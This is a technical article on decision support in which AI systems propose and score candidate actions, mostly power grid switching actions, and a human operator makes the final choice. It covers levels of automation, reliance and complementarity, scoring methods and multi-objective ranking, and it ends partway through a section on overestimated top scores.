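# Human choice among actions proposed and rated by AI

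## What it means to choose among actions an AI has rated

An AI system can support a decision by proposing several actions and giving each a number that estimates how good it would be, while a person makes the final choice. Engineers and researchers have tried this arrangement in power grids, medicine, aviation, military planning, robots and software agents, and also study it in laboratory games. It falls between two more familiar designs, software that only displays information and software that acts by itself.

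On a windy afternoon, wind farms on a power grid may produce more power than nearby consumers use, overloading the transmission line that carries the surplus away. If the overload isn't relieved quickly, protective equipment disconnects the line. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may fail in turn. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of remedy available to the person in the control room. One is to pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive. The other is a switching action, which changes how lines are connected inside a substation so that the current takes a different route. Switching costs next to nothing, but there are far too many options to consider them all. If each connection can go to either of two busbars (the conductors that join lines together), a grid with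 *k* connections has up to 2^*k* layouts. Twenty connections give more than a million, though not all of them are valid.

Suppose an AI system searches these possibilities and shows five switching actions on the screen, with scores out of 100: A at 80, B at 77, C at 74, D at 56 and E at 40. These are the *candidate actions*. An action's *score* is the system's numerical estimate of how good the action will be, and the *ranking* lists the actions from highest to lowest score. The *operator* is the person who decides, whether a grid operator, a doctor, a pilot, a commander or the user of a software agent. The action the operator picks is the *final choice*.

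The *action set* is the part of all possible actions from which the system allows or advises the operator to choose. In the example, it could include all five actions, or a designer could limit it to A, B and C. With a *strict* set, the operator cannot choose anything outside it, such as D. A *lenient* set is only advice, so the operator can still choose D or an action the system never listed.

The scores hold more information than the ranking because they include the size of the gaps between actions. A, B and C are within six points of each other, while D is 18 points below C. But each score is a forecast, so an 80 does not guarantee that action A will relieve the line. The person choosing also can't tell from the scores alone whether a three-point lead means much.

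### The scale of levels of automation

The standard vocabulary for such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully independent machines were not yet feasible, so Sheridan and Verplank set out the intermediate ways to divide a decision between person and computer. Most readers know the resulting scale in a condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and that Gawron reproduces in *Automation in Aviation* (2019). The table below paraphrases that version and adds the overloaded line.

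| Level | What the computer does | With the overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds a switching action alone |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every valid switching action |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists A to E |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows A; the operator may do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The system switches A once the operator says yes |
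| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | The system switches A unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The system switches A and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The operator learns of A by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides | The operator may or may not learn of A |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The operator has no part in it |

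At level 2 the system lists every option, but a complete list of a million layouts leaves the operator roughly where they were at level 1. At level 3 the system does the searching and the operator compares the options it finds. At level 4 the system suggests one option, and the operator must look for alternatives without help.

Approval at level 5 gives the operator much less choice than it may seem to. The operator can only approve or reject A, and rejecting it leaves the line overloaded with no alternative offered. With a list of five, an operator who rejects A can still choose B. The veto at level 6 gives even less choice, because silence counts as consent, even when the operator is busy with another alarm. From level 7 upwards, the operator can at most find out what happened.

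A list with scores falls between two rows of the scale. Five candidate actions without numbers would be level 3, but if the first has an 80 beside it, the system has also recommended it, which is close to level 4. Later versions of the scale deal with this better. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) restates it with nine levels, and at the third the computer "prioritizes alternative ways to do the task". The revised scale in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, has a level at which the computer suggests options and proposes one of them. Endsley and Kiris (1995) used only five levels, which Gawron also sets out. On their scale the scored list counts as decision support, where the system suggests and the human decides and acts.

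*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) returns to the 1978 table behind the scale and finds it more detailed and narrower in scope than the version in circulation. The table's title limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", and the table splits each level into functions, including getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. In the grid example, the AI system gets the options, and the operator selects one and starts it.

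Johnson and colleagues doubt that fetching options is the lesser role. They ask who holds the power if whoever gets the options can also filter them and the person choosing has no other way to learn what was possible. The objection seems right, and it applies to the five switching actions. An operator who sees only A to E can choose freely, but only among the actions the search returned, so a low number on the scale is weak evidence of human control. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* goes further and questions whether the levels predict human performance well enough to guide design. Sheridan remarked, in a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". The scale is useful for distinguishing a list of options from an approval button, but it does not show that either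 is safer.

### Why leave the choice to a person

The operator may know something that the AI system has no data on. For example, a repair crew may be at work in the substation that action A would switch, with no sensor reporting the crew. The system still rates A at 80, but the operator chooses B. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on mixed teams, lists this kind of context among the things that people have and models often lack. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE, describes grid operators as highly trained engineers with deep knowledge of the equipment and electrical behaviour of their own area. This reason for choosing B weakens as the system gets more of the information the operator has. If the crew schedule were connected to the system, the operator would lose that particular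 advantage.

The operator may also weigh goals differently. A grid system might score actions purely by how much overload they remove. The person in the control room could care as well about keeping the layout simple, or about the colleague who runs the neighbouring part of the same grid and has to live with the result. In principle a designer could write such concerns into the score. In practice some of them are hard to state in advance, and the operator notices them only when a particular action is on the screen. (An operator's private goals can be worse than the system's, of course. Avoiding blame is one.)

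Such differences should be established case by case. According to a taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues, cited in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), combining a person with a model is not enough reason to assume they will do well together. A designer should be able to name what the person adds, such as different information, objectives, models of the world or possible outputs.

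Someone has to answer for a blackout, so responsibility is a reason to leave the choice to the operator even if the operator would choose no better than the system. Marot and colleagues argue that running a grid demands coordination, accountability and explanation, and that only humans could reasonably supply these in 2020. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a working assistant that presents a ranked list and leaves the last step to the operator, expressly to preserve human control and accountability.

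Holding the operator responsible is fair only if they have a real opportunity to refuse. Sheridan points out that blame is easy to assign when hardware breaks but hard to assign when people slightly misunderstood what information the automation had or what it was doing. He wants developers to state clearly who has authority and who has responsibility. A person with ten seconds to decide and no way to test a proposed action would be responsible for the outcome without having much control over it.

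Leaving the choice to a human takes time. The grid assistant just mentioned produces its recommendations in under three seconds, so the human accounts for almost all of the delay. Sheridan lists what an air traffic controller must do when an automatic system signals a problem: drop an unrelated task, observe and understand the situation, decide, and then communicate with the aircraft. Marot and colleagues describe a similar load in grid control rooms, where operators watch dozens of screens and mostly explore remedies by hand before checking them in a simulator. With a ranked list, operators spend less time exploring remedies but some time comparing them. Whether the delay matters depends on the action and the emergency. Starting up a power station can take hours anyway, but a badly overloaded line may disconnect at once.

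Leaving the choice to a person also introduces errors. The operator can reject a good action for a bad reason or accept a bad one without examining it. A slower risk particularly worries Marot and colleagues: persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely on the system until they lose the expertise they would need when it fails. Full automation does not obviously avoid this problem. Bainbridge (1983), drawing on earlier work, noted that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. If people will be in the control room anyway, keeping them in practice has some value. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris that Gawron summarises, people responded correctly most often under manual control and least often under full automation.

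### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

*Over-reliance* is following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting the advice when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, distinguishes both from trust. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is what a person observably does. An operator can distrust the system and still follow its advice for lack of time.

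Suppose a careful simulation later shows that C was the best of the five switching actions. An operator who took A because the system rated it 80 has over-relied. If A was the best and the operator chose D instead, the operator has under-relied. We can learn little about either from how often an operator agrees with the system. An operator who always takes the top action never under-relies, and over-relies whenever the top action is wrong. This habit will produce good results with a very accurate system, but Raees and Papangelis do not call it appropriate reliance, because the operator is merely complying and has not told good advice from bad.

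The terms originated with advice that is simply right or wrong, such as a diagnosis, so they fit a scored list a little awkwardly. If A would have cleared the overload and B would have cleared it almost as well, an operator who chose B has technically rejected the right advice, but the outcome is barely worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) refers to advice that is desirable or helpful, which can vary by degree. For a list, it makes sense to ask how much worse the chosen action was than the best one available.

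*Complementarity* is the result when operator and AI system together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it through losses, a loss being a measure of error on a given set of cases. Complementarity holds when

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

Suppose that in 100 overloads the AI system alone would pick a poor action 20 times and the operator alone 30 times. If the two together pick a poor action only 15 times, they do better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. If they do so 24 times, the list has helped the operator, but the grid would have done better with the system acting alone. The second outcome is common. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites research in which human-AI teams, on average, did worse than the better of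 the two alone.

A person and an AI may together arrive at an action that neither favoured at first. For example, an operator might plan to pay a power station to cut its output, while the AI rates action A highest. After seeing the AI's list, the operator may choose action C instead of either. An interface that only let the operator accept or reject A would not show C.

Complementarity requires the human and the AI to differ in some way. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites earlier work that traces it to asymmetries of information and capability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models it with two thresholds for the AI's capability. Above the first, τ_aug, the AI improves the human's decisions. Above the second, τ_auto, it does better alone than the human does with its help. Complementarity is possible only if τ_aug is below τ_auto, so that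 there is a range in which the AI helps the human but would not do better alone.

The width of that range depends on λ, the overlap between what the human knows and what the AI knows. When λ is below one half, every level of AI capability up to τ_auto gives complementarity. As the overlap grows, τ_aug rises and τ_auto falls. The range narrows because people misuse the advice, in particular through correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's opinion as independent confirmation when both opinions rest on the same data. A weak AI then does more harm than good, and with a very strong AI it is better to bypass the human.

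An operator who knows about the repair crew is in the low-overlap case, where human choice can improve the result. If the operator sees only the line loads that the system also sees, the case is near the high-overlap end. If the system is also very capable, better decisions are little reason to keep that operator's choice, and the argument for keeping it has to rest on responsibility or on goals that the score leaves out.

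## Generating candidate actions and scoring them

Before an operator can choose from a list, software has to find actions worth listing and score each one. A power grid assistant from enliteAI, a company in Vienna, does both. It builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Dorfer and colleagues adapted its method so that the "game" is to keep a simulated grid running as long as possible.

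### The grid assistant, step by step

A module called the Grid State Observer compares the load on each power line with that line's limit. While the highest load stays below about 98% of the limit, the system only returns the grid to its default layout. Above that threshold, it starts a tree search.

The root of the tree is the grid in its present state. Each branch is a switching action. A simulator works out the state that would follow, and new branches grow from there. The full tree would be far too large to explore, so the search needs a rule for where to look next. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, a re-test of the method on a smaller grid, write the rule like this. In state *s*, follow the action *a* with the highest value of

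Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average reward the search has found after taking that action. P is the probability that a trained neural network assigns to the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, the sum counts all tries from that state, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for promising actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose P is 0.5 and the search has made 16 tries from this state. The bonus is 2c if none of those tries were of this action and 0.2c if nine were.

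Dorfer and colleagues stop the search early once it has found enough states from which the grid could run without help for a set time. In their example, the search stops after finding more than six such states, and the set time is ten steps, or 50 minutes. They then prefer the action whose branch keeps the grid running longest.

The operator sees the top results as a ranked list. According to *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, the operator can test each entry in a load-flow simulation, which calculates the power on every line from production, consumption and the grid's layout. The display also includes other safety checks, such as whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line (the "n-1" test). When the operator confirms an action, the system applies it and the Grid State Observer starts again with the new state.

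The test grid allowed 72,958 switching actions, too many to train on with the computing power available. Dorfer and colleagues therefore ran a brute-force search beforehand and kept only the 2,000 actions that most often came out best. The system cannot propose any other action to the operator, however well it would suit the situation.

### Benchmark results

The software that produces these recommendations in under three seconds can also run without an operator. Dorfer and colleagues tested it that way on a simulated grid with 118 substations. They ran 52 different weeks ten times each, with random line failures, and measured how much of the time the grid stayed up.

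| Method of control | Time steps survived |
|---|---|
| No action at all | 19.2% |
| The neural network's first choice, untested | 50.4% |
| All 2,000 switching actions simulated, best immediate result taken | 61.1% |
| The network's top 25 simulated, best immediate result taken | 65.3% |
| Changes to power station output only | 74.5% |
| Switching and output changes, combined where necessary | 82.1% |

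The last method also cut average *redispatch* (paid changes in power station output) from 988 to 396 megawatts per step.

The increase from 50.4% to 65.3% is the most relevant to a list of candidate actions. The same network produced both results, and the gain came entirely from testing 25 candidates instead of taking the first. When the software had to combine switching with redispatch, it tried the top five switching actions, and the first was the best one to pair with redispatch in only 65% of cases. These tests show that good actions can rank below first, but a program did the choosing, so they don't show that a person would find those actions.

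The assistant's developers also tested its plans against errors in the forecast. They made plans for the original forecast and then changed the wind power, for instance by raising it 25% in the east of the grid and lowering it 25% in the west. More than three quarters of the switching actions still did better than no action, but a small minority made the overload much worse, in some cases badly enough to threaten the grid. This is a good reason to let the operator test an action against several forecasts before confirming it.

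### Learned value functions

An 80 on the operator's screen could come from several quite different calculations. One is a *Q-value*, the future reward a system expects if it takes a certain action now and then continues with its usual strategy:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over possible futures. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step the grid stays up, and γ is 0.9. Action A clears the overload at once but leads to a blackout after two steps, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Action B leaves the line more heavily loaded but keeps the grid up for ten steps, so its Q-value is about 6.5 and it ranks above A, although a score based only on the next five minutes would have put A first.

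A learned value function is a neural network that estimates this number from experience. Its output is in units of reward, so the designer's choice of reward determines what the score means. Zetto and colleagues tried six rewards on a 14-substation grid. With the original reward, based on line loads and disconnected lines, the grid stayed up for 92.8% of a four-week test. With a simple reward for survival, it stayed up for 98.4%. With a composite reward that combined several goals, it stayed up for only about 56%, perhaps because the extra goals steered the search away from actions that would have kept the grid running.

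The estimate itself may also be poor. Dorfer and colleagues replaced the learned value function with a hand-written formula that assumes the current reward will continue for a while. The formula needed less training data and gave better results, although they caution that this might change with more computing power than the single graphics processor and 64 processor cores they used. Zetto and colleagues likewise found a learned Q-function the least effective of three ways to guide the search, mainly because it was slow. Search without learned guidance did almost as well as the hand-written formula, with much less training. The "AlphaZero" assistant seems to benefit more from searching and simulating than from learned values.

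Q-values have a further weakness when a person makes the final choice, because each one is calculated as if the system's own strategy will choose every later action. If an operator chooses B and then manages the next hour differently from how the system would, the Q-value of B was a forecast for a different sequence of actions.

### Simulating the consequences

A simulation can give a score with a direct physical meaning, such as "the busiest power line will be at 85% of its limit". The simplest program of this kind simulates every action one step ahead and picks the one with the lowest maximum line load. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, use such a program as a baseline and point out that it ignores everything after the next step and looks only at the busiest line, even if several others are close to their limits. Any mistake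 in the forecast or the grid model also carries over into the score.

Accurately simulating a power grid is slow because the full model, called AC (alternating current), includes voltages and losses and has non-linear equations. The usual approximation, called DC, still describes an alternating-current grid, but it assumes equal voltages and no losses. This makes the equations linear, so a computer can solve them far faster, as a large search requires.

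Planners at two European grid companies are testing ToOp, which uses both the DC and AC models. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes its search, which makes random changes to the grid layout, keeps the better results and combines them. Planners in Belgium try to settle on switching actions within 30 minutes, and those in Germany take about 45, so the tool has to finish within 15 minutes to leave time for review. It scored 768,064 layouts of one grid in three minutes using the DC model. ToOp then checks a selection of layouts with the AC model and sends planners only those that pass.

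On the second grid, only 16.9% passed. For many of the others, the AC calculation found no solution, which Westerbeck and colleagues suspect often means a collapse in voltage. About a quarter failed because the overload or the number of critical lines got worse under AC, although DC had shown an improvement. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) reports that in tests on 13 networks, the layout the DC model chose as best never had a workable AC solution. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) presents a linear model called DC+ that has much smaller errors than ordinary DC on three test grids.

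A varied list of candidate actions gives some protection against a faulty model. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* that the AlphaZero assistant picks its alternatives by a single value, so they may resemble each other and fail together. Their own method generates layouts that differ as much as possible while costing at most 5% more than the cheapest. On a 118-node grid, most of these alternatives spread the load better than the cheapest layout did, although the search did not aim for that. ToOp gets variety by keeping the best layout at each of several distances from the normal one, and GridOptions, another tool for grid planners, also offers deliberately different options.

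### What a fast model loses

A search like ToOp's depends on its *fitness function*, the rule that scores each layout. Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?*, ran ToOp's search with four fitness functions to find out how much the choice matters. Two use DC and two use AC. Within each pair, one function holds power station output fixed and adds up the remaining overload, while the other finds the cheapest workable output for the layout and uses its cost as the score. They judged the results by the AC function with adjustable output, the most complete of the four.

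The tests covered 50 congested situations on a 118-node grid, with four runs of each, and one situation on a 793-node grid. With the DC overload score, redispatch often cost more under the top layout than if nothing had been changed. Switching to AC while keeping the overload score did not help. In 199 of 200 runs on the smaller grid, the top result was the original layout, because the search found nothing with less overload. Both cost-based functions found cheaper layouts, and DC with adjustable output did better than AC with fixed output.

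With both DC functions, a similar share of layouts in the final collection had no AC solution, so adjusting the power stations did not fix that weakness of the fast model. Scoring layouts on overload alone caused a larger loss. Grid companies choose a layout first and adjust the power stations afterwards, and an overload score ignores how cheaply those adjustments could remove the remaining overload. These tests did not include the n-1 requirement that real grids must meet, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain.

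A list can partly help the operator here. On the smaller grid, the collections generated using overload scores often contained a layout that cut the cost, even when the top-ranked layout did not. The operator would need a separate cost calculation to find it, because the overload score ranks it too low. On the larger grid, the collections contained no such layout.

A fitness function needs to put layouts in the right order, even if its cost estimates are wrong. If it overestimates every cost by a million euros, the ranking is still correct. Bannmüller and colleagues measure ranking accuracy with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Without ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, five actions form ten pairs, so if two rankings agree on eight of them, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

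The measure was misleading on layouts from the reference search. The AC overload score ranked those layouts fairly well, but it did much worse on the layouts its own search had visited. In a typical situation, only 11 to 14% of the layouts from the other functions' searches also appeared in the reference collection. A designer should therefore test a score on the actions that its own system proposes, since a convenient set of examples may contain few of them.

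### Imitating past operators

A program can also learn from what experienced people did, and score an action by estimating how likely an expert would have been to take it in a similar situation. This can capture knowledge that no simulator has. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a switch that operators avoid using because it is in poor condition. The switch's condition may not be recorded in any database, but a program can still learn from the operators' choices to avoid it. OrderRex, which suggests medical orders to hospital doctors, learns in the same way from records of past care.

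Records of past actions rarely include the reasons for them. Donnot and colleagues had about 485,000 snapshots of the French grid, taken every five minutes between 2011 and 2016. The snapshots showed that a switch had moved, but not whether the operator was preventing an overload or doing maintenance. So they simulated the grid with its layout unchanged. If a line would have become overloaded, the switching action was plausibly a remedy. For the first six months of 2012, they simulated about 1.16 million such cases and found 81,476 unsafe ones. In 17,587 of those, one past action would have been enough to fix the problem. That gave them 3,266 different remedies to learn from. They left training the imitating program for later, and planned to test each of its proposals in a simulator before an operator saw it.

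Later studies trained such programs, but mostly to copy other software. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained a neural network on the decisions of two rule-based programs. It picked the same action as its teacher program in 76% of test cases. It seldom predicted rare actions, and it confused actions that the teacher had chosen in nearly identical situations. These errors mattered less than they might seem, because several actions may be good enough in a given situation. Acting alone, the network got the simulated grid through 96.3% of days, and through 99.0% when a simulation could block its bad proposals. The bias towards common actions may sometimes help, since an action that works in many situations is probably robust, but it is a danger in an unusual emergency, when the right remedy may be one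 that the teacher almost never used.

Copying only the expert's top choice discards information about the other actions. Hassouna and colleagues kept a score for every action their expert program had simulated. They subtracted the maximum line load from 1, divided the result by 0.01, and used the exponential function to convert these values into shares that add up to 1. If three actions would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95% of its limit, their shares are about 73%, 27% and almost zero. A network trained on these shares learns that the first two actions are reasonable and the third is not. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100, their best version scored 44.4, compared with 37.9 for the expert program it had learned from and 38.3 for a similar network that copied only top choices. Part of the gain came from an n-1 check on the ten highest-scoring actions.

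Even these improved shares measure only how an action compares with the others in the list, not how likely it is to work. If all the actions are bad, the least bad one can still get 73%.

### Ratings from a language model

Some decisions, such as a software agent's choice between three ways of answering a complaint, have neither a simulator nor a useful record of past choices. A language model can still score the options, because it can score almost anything a person can describe in words. There are three common ways to get a numerical score from one.

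The first uses *token probabilities*. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. A designer can describe the overloaded line and actions A to E, ask for the letter of the best one, and read off the probabilities of the five letters. If A gets 0.62, the model would write "A" in 62% of its answers, but this doesn't mean A has a 62% chance of relieving the line. Reordering the list or swapping the letters can also change the probabilities. The designer could instead score the full text of each action, but the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, so the longer description scores lower even if its action is better.

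*Direct ratings* are simpler. The designer prompts the model to rate each action from 0 to 100. This works with any language model and needs only one request per action, but the scale has no defined unit. Models tend to use a few round numbers, which produces ties, and the same action may get 75 on one occasion and 85 on another. Averaging several answers reduces this random variation. Token probabilities can also help. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the designer can record the weighted average, 4.4, instead of 4. Neither method removes errors that the model makes every time.

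*Pairwise comparisons* avoid the arbitrary scale. The designer gives the model two actions, has it pick the better one, and repeats this for other pairs. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so it is sensible to run each comparison in both orders. Covering every pair this way takes 20 comparisons for five actions and 2,450 for 50.

To turn the results into scores, designers often use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each action *i* a positive strength s_i and assumes that

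P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Suppose A has a strength of 4, B of 2 and C of 1. A should beat B in 4/6 or 67% of comparisons, and C in 4/5 or 80%. B should beat C in 2/3 or 67%. In practice the designer starts with the observed results and looks for the strengths that make them most probable. If A won 20 of 30 comparisons with B and 24 of 30 with C, and B won 20 of 30 with C, the strengths 4, 2 and 1 fit perfectly. So would 40, 20 and 10, because only the ratios matter.

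The strengths therefore don't measure whether any action is good enough. A could be four times as strong as C even if all three actions would fail. The formula also assumes that one number per action explains every comparison. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A by the same margin, the best fit gives all three equal strengths, which hides the contradiction. Thirty answers from one model make the score steadier, but they are not independent opinions. Whether an operator should trust the score depends on how well it agrees with expert judgement.

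### Choosing a method

Most working systems combine these methods, using a quick one to find candidates and a slower one to check them. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), for instance, describes a power grid controller that uses a learned policy and a prediction of overload risk to build a new set of candidates at each dangerous moment.

| Setting | Suitable method | Check before the operator sees the list |
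|---|---|---|
| Good simulator, few possible actions | Simulate every action in full | Repeat with different forecasts |
| Good simulator, millions of possible actions, little time | Search with a fast model | Run the full simulation on a varied shortlist |
| An action's effects unfold over many steps | Tree search, with learned values if they prove accurate | Confirm that the reward matches the operator's aim |
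| Good records of expert decisions, with goals that are hard to write down | Imitation | Remove decisions made for other reasons; simulate the proposals where possible |
| No simulator or records, short list of actions described in words | Pairwise comparisons by a language model | Ask in both orders; compare with expert judgement |
| No simulator or records, long list of actions described in words | Direct ratings, then pairwise comparisons of the best few | Repeat the ratings; compare with expert judgement |

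## Ranking actions with several objectives and uncertain scores

Operators usually want a switching action to relieve the overloaded line. They also want it to be easy to carry out, because every switch wears the equipment and brings a small risk of error. To put actions in a single order, a designer has to combine the separate ratings into one score. The usual method is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each rating by a weight for its importance and adds the results.

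Suppose a system rates three actions from 0 to 1 on relief of the overload and ease of switching.

| Action | Relief | Ease | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The last two columns differ only in their weights, but A ranks first in one and B in the other. The top-ranked action changes when the weight on relief crosses 0.625. A designer who chooses 0.6 instead of 0.65, perhaps without much thought, therefore decides which action the operator sees at the top.

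The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the rating it multiplies. If the designer doubled every ease rating and kept the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, B would overtake A by 0.84 to 0.75. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) trained one planning program with a weight of 0.7 on the number of hours a layout stays safe and 0.15 on each of two measures of line load. Hours and line loads have different units, so a reader can't tell from the weights alone how much extra load would offset one more safe hour.

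Grid companies also disagree about what to count. Of the two testing ToOp, one requires that a new layout not worsen the effects of a busbar failure, while the other leaves busbar failures out of its tests. Westerbeck and colleagues expect the scoring rule to keep changing.

### Actions that no weights put first

Neither A nor B beats action C on both objectives, but no choice of weights ranks C first. B scores at least as high as C when relief has a weight of 0.75 or less, and A does when the weight is 0.5 or more, so at every weight at least one of them scores as high as C or higher.

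This happens because the average of A and B would score 0.75 for relief and 0.45 for ease, which is better than C on both. A weighted sum in effect compares C with that average, although nobody can carry out half of A and half of B. An operator who needs at least 0.65 for relief and 0.35 for ease can use only C.

One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto set* contains every action that no other action dominates. A, B and C all belong to it, but a fourth action rated 0.6 and 0.3 would not, because C is better on both objectives. The system can drop that action without knowing the operator's priorities, so long as the ratings are accurate and cover everything the operator cares about. Dropping it would be a mistake if, for example, it were the only action that avoided a substation where a crew was working and the ratings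 didn't include the crew's safety.

Pareto sets can be enormous. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, worked out the complete set for one badly congested day on part of the Dutch grid. A plan gave a layout for each of the 24 hours. They compared plans on four objectives:

- the highest line load if any one element fails
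- the largest number of busbar couplers open at once (a coupler joins two busbars, so opening it splits the substation)
- the number of changes of layout
- the hours spent away from the normal layout

Their algorithm found 163,807,652 plans that no other plan dominated. Most of these shared their ratings with many others, so there were only 83 distinct trade-offs. In one of them, five layout changes brought the highest load down to about 80% of the limit. Every plan that kept the load below the limit stayed out of the normal layout all day. An operator who saw only the top plan from a weighted sum would not learn that removing the overload required this.

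An incomplete search can hide such trade-offs. Once the line loads were available, the exact algorithm took less than three minutes. Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search for 30 minutes on the same problem. Its best configuration found nine of the 83 trade-offs, and no configuration found a plan without an overload. An operator who saw only those results could easily have concluded that switching could not solve the problem. However, the exact result covers only one day, uses the simplified DC model and treats the forecast as certain.

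### GridOptions

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has built GridOptions, a tool that offers operators switching plans with a range of trade-offs. The plans are for the next day and cover an area with nine controllable substations. As Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool*, the tool first calculates the line loads for every relevant layout in every hour and keeps layouts that stay within the limits for long stretches. Then it draws many random sets of weights for five objectives, which cover line loads, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. For each set, it finds the plans with the best weighted sums.

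An action like C would never rank first, however many sets of random weights the tool drew. But GridOptions keeps several plans for each set, so it can keep C as a runner-up. With weights of 0.4 on relief and 0.6 on ease, C scores 0.52, behind B at 0.66 but ahead of A at 0.48.

This produces far more plans than an operator could read, so the tool groups them by the substations they switch. From each group it takes the best plan for each objective, the plan with the best average and a few plans with very little switching. That usually leaves 20 to 30 plans, which it checks with the full AC model. Grouping preserves differences that the objectives don't measure, since two plans may produce the same line loads by switching different substations.

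Each plan has a row on the dashboard showing the highest line load, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for every hour. Yellow and red mark loads above warning thresholds. The operator can sort and filter the plans, open the detailed calculations behind each one and decide how to trade off the objectives. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%, but they left a detailed analysis of many days for future work.

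The first version in the control room did less than this design allows. Generating new plans every evening meant long waits, and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could use it. The developers therefore moved the search offline and gave operators a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month after discussion with them. Only the AC check and the display ran each day. In a case study by LF Energy (2026), a foundation for open-source energy software, TenneT lists machine-learning topology optimisation among its measures against congestion.

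Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance because it gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is plausible, but the user study of the tool did not test it. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, observed all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. Everyone completed the 11 tasks, four of them without any help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust averaged 69. Three operators also rated the tool's usability at 92 and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had picked two of them for their excellent task results. The operators could clearly use the tool, but none of the test cases included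 a poor proposal, so the study cannot show whether they would catch one.

A fixed set of weights would suit grid operators' work badly. Koster's design thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), is based partly on two half-shifts in a TenneT control room. Koster reports that operators sometimes accept a load of 100 to 120% of the limit if a failure occurs. They allow overhead lines more leeway than underground cables, which cool less well. Koster also saw an overload that no forecast had predicted. The senior operator relieved it with a quick fix that temporarily put the grid at greater risk, and then had to compare forecasts with measurements across several systems to find the cause. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours, so ratings based on them can soon be out of date.

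### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose five actions each have a true value of 60, and the system's scores have independent errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each action's score is right on average, but the action with the highest error ranks first, and its score is too high by 11.6 points on average. With 30 actions, the average excess is 20.4 points.

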